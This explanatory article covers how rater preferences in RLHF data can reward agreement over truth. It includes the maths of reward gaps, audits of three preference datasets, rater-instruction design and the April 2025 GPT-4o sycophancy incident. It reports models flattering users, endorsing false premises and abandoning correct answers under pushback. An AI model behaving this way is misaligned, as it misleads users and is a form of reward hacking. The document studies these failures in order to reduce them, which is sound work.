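# Keeping agreement from beating truth in preference data: rater instructions, answer-checking and the combining of ratings

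## How human ratings train a model, and where agreement enters

Chat models such as ChatGPT get part of their behaviour from human judgements. A rater, who is usually paid, reads a question and two possible answers and picks the better one. The developer stores these choices, called preference data, and uses them to train the model through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers rely on this method because nobody can write a formula for a clear or tactful answer, but most people can recognise one when they see two answers side by side.

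Raters sometimes pick the answer that agrees with the user over the answer that is true. The record shows only which answer a rater chose, not whether they chose it for its accuracy or its pleasant tone.

Suppose a user writes that they have the flu and that antibiotics will clear it. This is wrong because a virus causes flu, and antibiotics act on bacteria. Answer A warmly agrees and wishes the user a quick recovery. Answer B corrects the user, explains the difference between viruses and bacteria, and suggests resting and calling a doctor if symptoms get worse. A false-premise prompt is one like this, in which the user states or implies something untrue. A and B are a mixed pair because one agrees with the user and the other corrects them.

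### From two answers to a trained model

The standard method goes back to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, raters wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3, a model built to continue text, to imitate those answers. Second, raters ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts, between four and nine answers at a time. The team used the pairs of answers in each ranking to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single numerical score. Third, the model trained in the first step answered another set of prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The reward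 model replaced the raters in this third step, so its errors also affected the training.

To get from choices to scores, most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in its usual form. In words: the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores. In symbols, with a and b for the two scores:

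P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give an even chance. Training uses the formula in reverse to find the scores that best explain the observed choices. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer A, the warm answer about antibiotics, the best-fitting score difference is ln(60/40), or about 0.41 in A's favour. The reward model then accurately reflects the raters' preferences, but it favours the answer that is wrong about the flu.

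The effect of that difference on the chat model depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training or selection pushes the model towards high-scoring answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of the third step. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score), where β is the pressure, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose the model agreed with the flu user 30% of the time before this step, and every agreeing answer scores 0.41 above every correcting one. The share of agreeing answers rises to 39% with β at 1, and to roughly three quarters with β at 5. If 60 of the 100 raters had preferred B, the share would have fallen to 22% with β at 1 and 5% with β at 5.

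So a slight preference among raters, whether for agreement or for correction, can become a strong habit in the model. Shapira and colleagues tested this with publicly available reward models. They drew several answers to each false-premise prompt, kept the highest-scoring one, and repeated this with more draws. More draws made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement on average, and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. The reward models favoured agreement on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts and correction on most.

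Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chat model on the pairs, so a bad label affects the chat model directly. Many also replace some of the raters with AI judges. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent, though he expects large operations to keep some human data. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little systematic bias, and that AI data is the reverse. Raters' preference for agreement seems to be an exception to what he says about human data, since he lists sycophancy among the biases that come from people and that often fall outside the criteria they are given.

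### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with or validating the user where the facts or the situation call for correction. Agreeing with a user who is right, even warmly, is not sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues count an answer as sycophantic only if the belief in the prompt is false and the answer endorses it. They also exclude errors that come from ignorance. A model that recommends antibiotics for flu even when asked neutrally lacks knowledge, and improving the rating process to address agreement may not fix that. Asking the same question without the user's belief is a quick way to tell sycophancy from ignorance.

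Other researchers define sycophancy differently. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses active affirmation of the user's views as its working definition, which would include affirming a correct view. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026), Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. About 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed considerably about which behaviours count as sycophancy, especially when the behaviour concerned the user as a person (softened feedback, for example) rather than the user's claims. Open agreement with a checkable error was by far the most studied form, covered by 44 of the 70 papers.

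Only 11 of the papers covered a less obvious form, in which the model carries on without addressing the user's mistake. For example, if a user wrongly believes that antibiotics work on flu, an answer might explain that they are best taken at regular intervals and that the user should finish the course. The answer never claims that antibiotics work on flu, but it leaves the mistake uncorrected. Anyone collecting preference data has to decide in advance how raters should treat such an answer, because a rater who looks only for false sentences will pass it.

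### Where agreement can win

Agreement has several ways into the data, and a measure that closes one can leave the others open.

| Where agreement can win | What happens with the flu pair | Measures that act there |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own liking | The user hoped for good news and approves of A | Have someone other than the user judge the answers |
| The rater's own belief | The rater also thinks antibiotics clear flu | Choose raters who know the subject, give them means to look things up, supply a reference answer (a fact established beforehand) |
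| Warm or confident wording | A sounds kind and certain, B sounds fussy | Instruct raters to judge truth and reasoning before tone; check the claims themselves |
| An instruction that puts helpfulness first | The rater takes "helpful" to mean going along with the user's plan | Change the order of priorities in the instructions |
| The rule for combining votes | Two raters out of three pick A, and the majority label is A | Use a different rule, or weight raters by their accuracy on gold questions (items with a known right judgement, slipped into the work) |

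Raters may vote for A because they believe it or because its warm wording appeals to them. The vote looks the same in the data, but the two causes need different remedies. Shapira and colleagues describe one rater who shares the user's misconception and another who knows better but still favours the answer that feels supportive or saves the user's face. An instruction to put truth first can change the vote of the rater who knows better, but the mistaken rater will follow it conscientiously and still vote for A.

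Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared belief matters a lot, the worst arrangement is to have the person who wrote the prompt also judge the answers, since that person by definition shares the prompt's misconception. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes a similar remark by John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT authors, that sycophancy probably results when the same person does the prompting and the labelling. Neither backs the idea with an experiment. It is plausible enough to act on, but a rater who didn't write the prompt may misread what the user wanted, as Ouyang and colleagues conceded of their own raters, who mostly judged answers to other people's prompts. Lambert points out that the two roles are even harder to separate in long conversations, because somebody has to write the next message in real time, and the natural person to do it is the one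 already judging the replies.

InstructGPT also shows how an instruction can tilt the data. During training, Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations, they had raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first because this was what they really cared about. The reward model was therefore trained on different priorities from those used to judge the finished model. InstructGPT still gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. But the team listed a failure to detect instructions with false premises among its remaining mistakes. Nobody tested whether the helpfulness-first instruction caused this failure.

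Combining votes from more raters helps when their mistakes point in different directions. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that most raters share, even when each rater works alone, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They hypothesize that stress from working conditions creates such a bias, but they have no measurements yet. The same arithmetic applies to any shared bias, including one caused by a widespread belief about antibiotics. Agreement among raters is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that figure would be just as high if they shared a few misconceptions.

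### Acting before the reward model or after it

All the measures in the table change the preference data before anyone trains a reward model on it. The alternative is to accept the data and correct the reward model's scores afterwards, and Shapira and colleagues argue for a version of that. They place the root cause in the preference data but think that removing human bias there is often infeasible. Their correction subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic than it was before.

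Developers still have two reasons to fix the preference data itself. First, the later correction depends on somebody knowing which prompts contain a false belief, and on an automatic detector recognising when an answer endorses it. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that any practical detector will be noisy, and that a model trained against it may exploit its systematic errors. Knowing that the flu prompt is false is also most of what a rater needs to judge the pair properly, so a developer who has that knowledge may as well use it during rating. The second reason is more basic. In their analysis, optimisation amplifies a lean already in the scores and does not create one, so removing a lean from the data leaves later training less to amplify. A careful developer would probably want both approaches.

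### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-documented failure of this kind in a commercial product, the part of the process where OpenAI saw the problem did not involve paid raters. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

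According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish a test that isolates the thumbs data or say what the primary signal consisted of, so the episode is not evidence that paid raters had been the safeguard. Lambert infers that OpenAI had trained a separate reward model to predict the clicks and that this model proved too easy to exploit, which is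 consistent with OpenAI's account but not confirmed in it.

Before launch, the new version did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No evaluation in the launch process measured it. OpenAI gave the users' positive signals more weight than the testers' concerns, and later called that the wrong decision. The A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These measured user approval, which the new reward signal had also pushed up, so the tests were unlikely to catch a model that had become too good at winning approval.

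A user's thumbs-up and a rater's choice both become numbers in a training run, but users and raters judge answers under different conditions. The flu user sees only answer A, doesn't know that B was possible, and clicks before finding out whether the antibiotics worked. Nobody has asked them to consider whether the answer is true. A rater sees both answers and follows instructions. InstructGPT's raters had passed a screening test, had written guidance for each task, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. None of this guarantees that a rater is right about antibiotics, but the developer can change each part of it. The developer has no such control over how users click, but the clicks are still useful. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so it is a reasonable way to find conversations for raters to review.

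## Measuring whether a dataset rewards agreement over truth

OpenAI had no figure for sycophancy to weigh against its good A/B test results. A developer can get one from the preference data before training on it. The usual measure is the agreement gap, which is how often raters prefer the more agreeing answer minus how often they prefer the less agreeing one. Suppose raters preferred the more agreeing answer in 45 of 100 pairs and the less agreeing one in 30, and the two answers agreed with the user equally in the other 25. The gap would be +15 points.

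That figure alone doesn't show a problem, because raters should prefer agreement when the user is right. If most of the 100 users made correct claims, careful rating might produce a gap of +15. The gap becomes useful when calculated separately for true and false claims, which the early research did not do.

### Describing each pair by its features

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A feature took the value +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were equal.

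The team fitted a logistic regression, which looks for the weights that best predict the crowdworkers' choices:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₃f₂₃)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score difference written as a weighted sum of features. The Bayesian regression started from the assumption that each weight was probably close to zero and produced a range of plausible values for each.

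On held-out pairs, the regression predicted the preferred answer 71.3% of the time. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%, so the 23 features captured most of what could be predicted. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 points, from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's views was among the strongest features, and remained so when the team left out a sixth of the data at a time or one of the other features. In some of those reruns, an authoritative tone mattered more. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being preferred.

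The regression has one weight for agreement across the whole dataset, and GPT-4 did not record whether the user was right. Raters who strongly favour agreement with correct users and mildly punish agreement with mistaken ones could therefore produce the same modest positive weight as raters who mildly favour agreement with everybody. Including truthfulness as a separate feature helps, but it can't show a preference for agreement that reverses when the user is wrong.

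### The audit, step by step

In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by labelling the user's claims. Anyone checking a dataset can follow most of their procedure.

Measuring whether a dataset rewards agreement requires prompts that contain a claim, since a request for a poem about rain, for example, gives the model nothing to agree with. The team sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three public datasets and kept the 41,783 in which the user made a claim. Claims included statements of fact, moral judgements, users' opinions of their own work and beliefs about the AI. The examples they kept had more than two claims each on average, so each claim has to be graded separately.

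**Label each claim's validity.** This should happen before anyone looks at the answers, because a persuasive answer can sway the person doing the labelling. The team used seven labels:

| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Good evidence supports the claim | The Earth orbits the Sun |
| Partially valid | The claim is partly true but lacks an important qualification | Cutting out all carbohydrates is the healthiest diet |
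| Invalid | Evidence refutes it | Antibiotics cure flu |
| Unsupported | Evidence could settle it, but none backs it up | Turmeric cures arthritis |
| Contested | Experts disagree, with evidence on both sides | Remote work is more productive |
| Religious or value-based | Evidence is the wrong tool | Eating meat is wrong |
| Unverifiable | It concerns the user's own experience | My boss yelled at me today |

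When a prompt contained several claims, the team gave it the worst label that applied to any of them. They also recorded the stakes and how open the user seemed to disagreement, which turned out to matter.

The team scored how far each answer agrees on a scale from 0 to 6: strong challenge (0), soft challenge (1), clarifying questions (2), neutral (3), omission (4), implicit validation (5) and explicit validation (6). The answer that tells a flu patient to take antibiotics at regular intervals would get a 4 or a 5, although every sentence in it is true. The team also flagged answers that failed to challenge a claim they should have challenged, and answers that strongly challenged a valid claim. Both flags are worth keeping, because a developer who tracked only wrongful agreement could reduce it by favouring answers that contradict everyone.

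An AI model did this grading, so its verdicts need to be checked against human ones. Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers by hand, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 275. It caught all 131 cases of inappropriate agreement, and its 24 errors were all false alarms. Deciding which of two answers agrees more is harder. When the team ran three AI graders on the same 14,201 pairs, any two of them gave the same verdict (more, less or equal) on only 54 to 61%. Random mistakes in these comparisons shrink the measured gap. If a grader reverses the direction in one in five untied pairs, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 6. A grader can also be biased in one direction. In a separate experiment, the team found that grading criteria written to promote values such as supportiveness can reward agreement. Having people grade a few hundred pairs would show how serious either problem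 is.

**An auditor should calculate the gap for each kind of claim.** The gap's standard error is roughly √((more + less − gap²) / n), where "more" is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more than the other, and "less" is the share in which it agreed less. For all 18,060 HH-RLHF pairs, this gives a 95% margin of about 1 point either way. For a slice of 100 pairs with the same shares, the margin is about 15 points, so even a fairly large gap could be due to chance. A 5-point margin on invalid claims requires around 900 pairs that contain them, and the auditor may have to search for these deliberately.

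The reward model also needs testing, because it may learn something broader from the labels than which responses raters preferred. This test needs some more theory and comes after the results below.

### What the audit found in three datasets

Besides HH-RLHF, Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between answers from two models, and Community Alignment, a dataset in which people in five countries chose among four answers. For Community Alignment, they compared the chosen answer with each of the other three. The last column of the table below excludes ties.

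| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Equally | Less | Agreement gap | More agreeing answer wins, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

All three gaps are positive, and they stayed positive under the other two graders. Splitting them by the kind of claim gives a more complicated picture:

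| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

Much of the gap in favour of agreeing answers comes from cases where the user is right and agreement is the correct response. Where the user is wrong, the datasets differ. Arena voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeing answer. A common explanation of sycophancy, that raters like flattery and models learn to supply it, is therefore incomplete. If it were the whole explanation, the gap should be wide in all of these cases.

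Some of the preference for agreement is a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected. In Arena, when exactly one of the two answers wrongly challenged a valid claim, voters chose the other answer about 74% of the time.

The simple explanation still has some support, though the small overall numbers partly hide it. On the yes-or-no flag for inappropriate agreement, the gap was only about 2 points in HH-RLHF and Arena and practically zero in Community Alignment. But in most pairs both answers had the same flag, and we can learn little from those pairs about whether raters reward the fault. Among HH-RLHF pairs in which exactly one answer had the flag, raters chose that answer 58% of the time (8.8% of all pairs, against 6.4% in which they chose the other answer). The figure was 55% in Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The HH-RLHF figure is close to the 60% assumed in the previous section's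 flu example.

Even Community Alignment may have a problem with invalid factual claims, where it matters most. Among raters in the United States, the gap on these claims was +10.1, but this is based on only 375 comparisons from about 125 choices, so the true figure could be much smaller. In the same group, the gap on contested claims about the user's own character or abilities was −14.2. Large gaps like these can cancel out and leave an overall gap near zero.

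The gap also varied with the user's attitude. On valid claims in Arena, it was +21.8 when the user seemed closed to disagreement and +13.4 when the user invited it. On invalid claims from users who invited criticism, the gap was −3.5. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so a person who wants validation can vote for it.

### Why the comparison does not isolate the effect of instructions

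HH-RLHF asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request, while Arena lets visitors choose whatever they like. Community Alignment was designed to study differences in values, which may have encouraged raters to think harder about what they were endorsing. These differences are not enough to conclude that Community Alignment had better instructions or that other developers should copy them.

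However, the instructions are only one of many differences between the datasets. About 92% of the HH-RLHF examples involved factual claims, compared with 59% in Community Alignment, which had far more claims about users themselves. Arena had more invalid claims than HH-RLHF and more users who seemed closed to disagreement. The raters came from different places, and the answers came from different models. Community Alignment's answers also tended to agree with the user to the same degree, so its raters had fewer chances to show a preference either way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues could partly rule out language as an explanation, because the gap was still only +0.7 in the English part of Community Alignment.

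Comparing the same kind of claim across datasets removes only some of these differences. To isolate the effect of the instructions, a developer would have to give the same pairs to raters from the same pool and randomly assign each rater one set of instructions.

### From votes to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues worked out which feature of the votes determines whether a reward model will favour agreement. They consider only pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, because a choice between two corrections may show which explanation raters find clearer, but not whether they prefer agreement to correction.

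For each mixed pair, let p be the chance that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. The mixed-pair bias statistic, B, is the average log-odds of agreement winning:

B = average of ln(p / (1 − p)) over the mixed pairs

An even contest contributes 0, a 60% win contributes +0.41, and a 40% win contributes −0.41. The pairs should reflect the answers the model produces, with common answers counting more than rare ones.

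The reward gap is the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and there is enough data, the reward gap equals B. This is because, under Bradley-Terry, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a pair is the agreeing answer's score minus the correcting answer's score, and averaging this over all the mixed pairs gives the reward gap. So the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average exactly when B is positive.

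B and the average win rate can give opposite results. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because agreeing there means telling the flu patient to take a double dose. Agreement seems to be ahead, with an average win rate of 54%. But B averages 0.405 for each of the first nine pairs and −4.595 for the tenth, which gives about −0.095, so the reward model will on average score agreement slightly below correction. The reverse case is more worrying. If agreement wins 40% of the time in nine pairs and 99% in the tenth, its average win rate is only 46%, but B is about +0.095, so the reward model will on average score agreement slightly above correction.

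Calculating B requires several votes on each pair, and many datasets have only one. Even with five votes, a unanimous result gives infinite log-odds. A standard fix is to add half a vote to each side, so five votes to none becomes 5.5 to 0.5, which gives log-odds of 2.40. B then depends heavily on this fix wherever raters are nearly unanimous, so an auditor should report the win rate alongside B.

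Real choices may not fit Bradley-Terry either. Shapira and colleagues constructed a set of preferences among four answers for which B is +0.316 but the fitted reward gap is −0.066. They also proved a bound on how far apart the two can be. If every win rate, real and predicted, lies between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions on mixed pairs are off by 2 percentage points on average, the reward gap is at least B − 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.9), or B − 0.22. Under those conditions, the reward model must favour agreement if B is 0.41, but may or may not if B is 0.1.

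### Testing the reward model directly

A developer who already has a reward model can measure its gap without estimating anything from votes. There is reason to do this even when the labels look sound, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a dataset full of correct users may teach a reward model that agreement is good in general. They did not train a model to test this.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions that Sharma and colleagues had compiled, mostly about general knowledge and common misconceptions. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer but admitted being unsure. In others, the model had already answered and the user asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a chat model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's position and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three reward models trained on human comparisons, the largest about 17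 times the size of the smallest, then scored all 128 answers.

Agreement scored higher than truth on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts with each of the three reward models, so a larger model did not help within the range of sizes tested. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

A developer repeating the test can fix some of its weaknesses. A model told to support the user may also write more warmly, and the team did not control for length or sentiment, so part of the gap could come from style. Writing each answer in a warm and a plain version would separate agreement from style, since the developer could then compare warm agreement with a warm correction. The prompts also need checking, because one published example asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and one template has the user suggest the correct answer. Agreement isn't an error in either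 case, so some of the 30 to 40% may not be rewarded mistakes.

Contested claims have no correct answer to compare against, but a developer can present the same dispute from both sides. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests chat models this way, using posts from people asking whether they were in the wrong. A model counts as sycophantic if it clears both parties to the same quarrel. A reward model can be tested similarly. If it scores agreement higher whichever side the user takes, it is favouring agreement rather than one of the positions.

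### How training enlarges a gap

If all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers another, the idealised training described earlier multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by e^(β × gap), where β is the pressure and the gap is the agreeing score minus the correcting score. If the gap is one point and 30% of the model's answers agree with a false belief before training, the odds start at 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43. Training raises them to 1.16 when β is 1, so 54% of answers agree, and to 8.6 when β is 3, so 90% agree.

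Sharma's team measured a smaller effect of 6 points. That is a 56% win rate, which corresponds to a score difference of only 0.24, but with β at 5 it would still raise the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 59%. Pressure has no natural unit, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and don't forecast any particular training run.

The result also depends on how often the model agrees with false beliefs to begin with. Given the same one-point gap, a starting share of 1% rises to about 3% with β at 1 and 17% with β at 3. If the model never agrees with false beliefs at the start, the share stays at zero for either value of β.

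An average gap can also be misleading when scores vary within each group. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually persuasive, score 3. Correcting answers then average 1 and agreeing answers 0.15. If agreeing answers start at a 30% share, that share falls to 24% with β at 1 but rises to 90% with β at 3, because strong pressure heavily favors the few answers with the highest scores. An auditor should therefore check which answers score highest as well as the averages.

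Best-of-N selection keeps whichever of N answers the reward model scores highest, which pushes outputs toward what the model favors without any training. If 30% of answers agree with the user and every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, an agreeing answer is selected whenever at least one is drawn. The chance of that is 1 − 0.7^N, or 76% with four draws. If every correcting answer scores higher instead, an agreeing answer is selected only when all four agree, which happens less than 1% of the time.

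In the test described earlier, Shapira and colleagues found that best-of-N moved sycophancy in the direction the reward gap predicted. This is partly to be expected, since best-of-N selects the answers that the reward model scores highest. But they had measured the gap on answers written for the test, and it still predicted the direction of change in the ordinary answers of a different chat model, which suggests that this easier test is a fair guide.

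Results from a commercial reward model were more mixed. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 chat model, to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers, a method called best-of-N. This reduced how often the answers chosen agreed with a user's wrong suggestion or repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, repeating the user's mistake became more common, and so did adjusting feedback to suit the user's taste. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the preference data can't account for all of it. The team also tried to make the same reward model favor truthful answers by adding a request for honesty to the start of each conversation. Best-of-N with that version produced less sycophantic answers, so the ordinary version sometimes passed over a less sycophantic answer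 that was available.

### When the labels look clean

An audit of labels can find agreement only where it appears in the answers. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, an openly documented chat model trained directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They asked it factual questions, objected when it answered correctly, and counted how often it then switched to a wrong answer. It switched 12% of the time before training on the pairs and 32% afterwards.

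The cause was which model had written each answer, and it wasn't visible in the pairs themselves. Only 4% were conversations of more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11, none of which showed a model giving in to a mistaken user. In about half the pairs, a large model had written every preferred answer and a small model every rejected one, on the assumption that the large model writes better. The large model also gave in to mistaken users 22.5 times as often. When the team trained on those pairs alone, OLMo switched 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels to prefer the small model's answers, it switched 0.6% of the time. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs had little effect, because the influence was spread thinly over the whole dataset.

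No humans labelled these pairs, so the result may not fully carry over to human preference data. The risk is still plausible wherever raters choose between a stronger and a weaker model and usually prefer the stronger one. Pairs labelled by an AI judge, with answers from 23 different models, had less than half the effect of the full dataset.

To check for this, a developer needs to record which model wrote each answer and how often that model gives in to a mistaken user. Suppose model X gives in 40% of the time and model Y 10%, and raters prefer X's answer in 70% of pairs. The average rate of giving in is then 31% for the models behind the preferred answers and 19% for those behind the rejected ones, a ratio of 1.6. Blank and colleagues found that the logarithm of this ratio accounted for about three quarters of the variation in sycophancy among 15 models they trained. Taking both answers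 in each pair from the same model should bring the ratio close to 1, unless raters favour that model's more sycophantic answers. The rest of the audit measures whether raters do this.

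## Writing instructions that put truth first

The InstructGPT team put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in its final evaluations. The excerpt it published from the instructions for these evaluations is a good starting point for a developer who wants to put truth first from the beginning.

Under these instructions, a helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps with the task. A truthful answer contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. A harmless answer avoids physical, psychological or social harm, including harm from bad real-world advice. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness. However, raters should prefer the more helpful answer if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task isn't in a high-stakes domain such as therapy, loan applications, or medical or legal advice.

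Flu is a medical matter, so the exception doesn't apply and answer B wins. Suppose instead that a user wants a birthday toast comparing a friend to Einstein, who the user thinks failed maths at school. One answer is a funny toast that repeats the myth, and the other corrects it but offers only two flat sentences. The funny toast is much more helpful, its error is small and the stakes are low, so it wins under the exception. Many people would accept that verdict, but the rater has to decide what counts as "much", "slightly" and "high-stakes", and a rater who likes agreeable answers can stretch all three. The reward model's training data also doesn't record why the funny toast won, only that an answer repeating a false belief beat one correcting it.

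The instructions were stricter about false premises. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should refute the premise. Saying that the matter is unclear isn't enough. By the same standard, an answer would fail if it told the flu patient that the evidence on antibiotics is mixed.

For borderline cases, the team asked raters which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. This tiebreaker is risky for false-premise prompts because it brings the user's preferences back into the rating, and a flu patient, for example, may well prefer good news.

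The team described two difficulties with putting truth and harmlessness first during training. Different applications carry different risks, and a model that learns to refuse some requests may start refusing innocent ones. Both difficulties concern refusals, but Answer B corrects the user without refusing anything, so neither is a strong reason to put helpfulness first on false-premise prompts.

### What other projects asked of their raters

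| Dataset | What raters did | How agreement could still win |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training | Ranked answers, with helpfulness first | "Helpful" can mean going along with the user's plan |
| InstructGPT, final evaluations | Compared answers, with truthfulness and harmlessness first | The exception for low-stakes tasks |
| HH-RLHF | Picked the more helpful answer, as if they had written the request | A rater who imagines being the user may also imagine hoping for good news |
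| Community Alignment | Picked the answer they preferred out of four | A rater may sincerely prefer reassurance |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Scored each answer on five scales, then compared the two | A rater may give a wrong but pleasant answer a high overall score |

To collect Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues trained raters, tested their attention, had them explain their choice in 44% of comparisons, and had people audit the explanations (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026). These steps help to show that a rater read the answers and thought about them, but a careful rater can still prefer a false answer. In one published explanation, a rater praises an answer for its measured advice and for recognising that children develop at their own pace. Those are sensible reasons to prefer an answer about parenting, but "measured advice" could also describe a calm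 but mistaken recommendation to take antibiotics for flu.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from NVIDIA, has the most detailed of these instructions. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. They ticked boxes for specific faults, wrote 50 to 250 words justifying each helpfulness score, and briefly explained their final preference. They could use a search engine but not a chatbot.

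Wang and colleagues told raters to base their preference on overall helpfulness first and correctness second. Their helpfulness score summarizes all the other scores, including correctness, so an answer with a serious factual mistake should lose on helpfulness too. The order resembles the one InstructGPT used in training, where "helpfulness" had a different meaning. Raters were also told to generally prefer an answer that addresses a false premise. They could tick a box to mark an answer that should have done so but didn't, though only if the omission made the answer confusing or misleading.

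Raters skipped any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the flu example would probably never have received a rating. This rule keeps both good and bad medical labels out of the data, so a developer who adopts it needs another source of training examples for the subjects where false agreement does the most damage.

### Choosing what to ask

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have no settled preference to record. They looked at datasets in which the same person had rated the same or similar material more than once. One rater scored an identical reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. An accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching got 89 and 15 from the same person. The team chose these extreme cases because the scores were inconsistent, but the second is worrying because the question had a correct answer.

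Ghafouri and colleagues describe five situations that produce unreliable ratings: generic content that nobody has a view about, abstract criteria such as "helpful", answers with conflicting qualities, time pressure, and forms that force a choice. "Helpful" might mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. In the flu pair, a rater who takes it to mean emotionally supportive would prefer A. The proposed remedies are mostly changes to the form and the working conditions, such as concrete criteria with examples, separate scores, explicit priorities and realistic deadlines. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether these remedies improve the ratings.

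A single overall choice is quick and produces the form of data a reward model needs, but it can give truth too little weight. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers give answers an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A second group checked the same answers for ten kinds of error: harmful content, poor grammar, acting outside a chatbot's role, repetition, unreasonable refusal, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting the request, and self-contradiction. Refusals lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors lowered it by much less.

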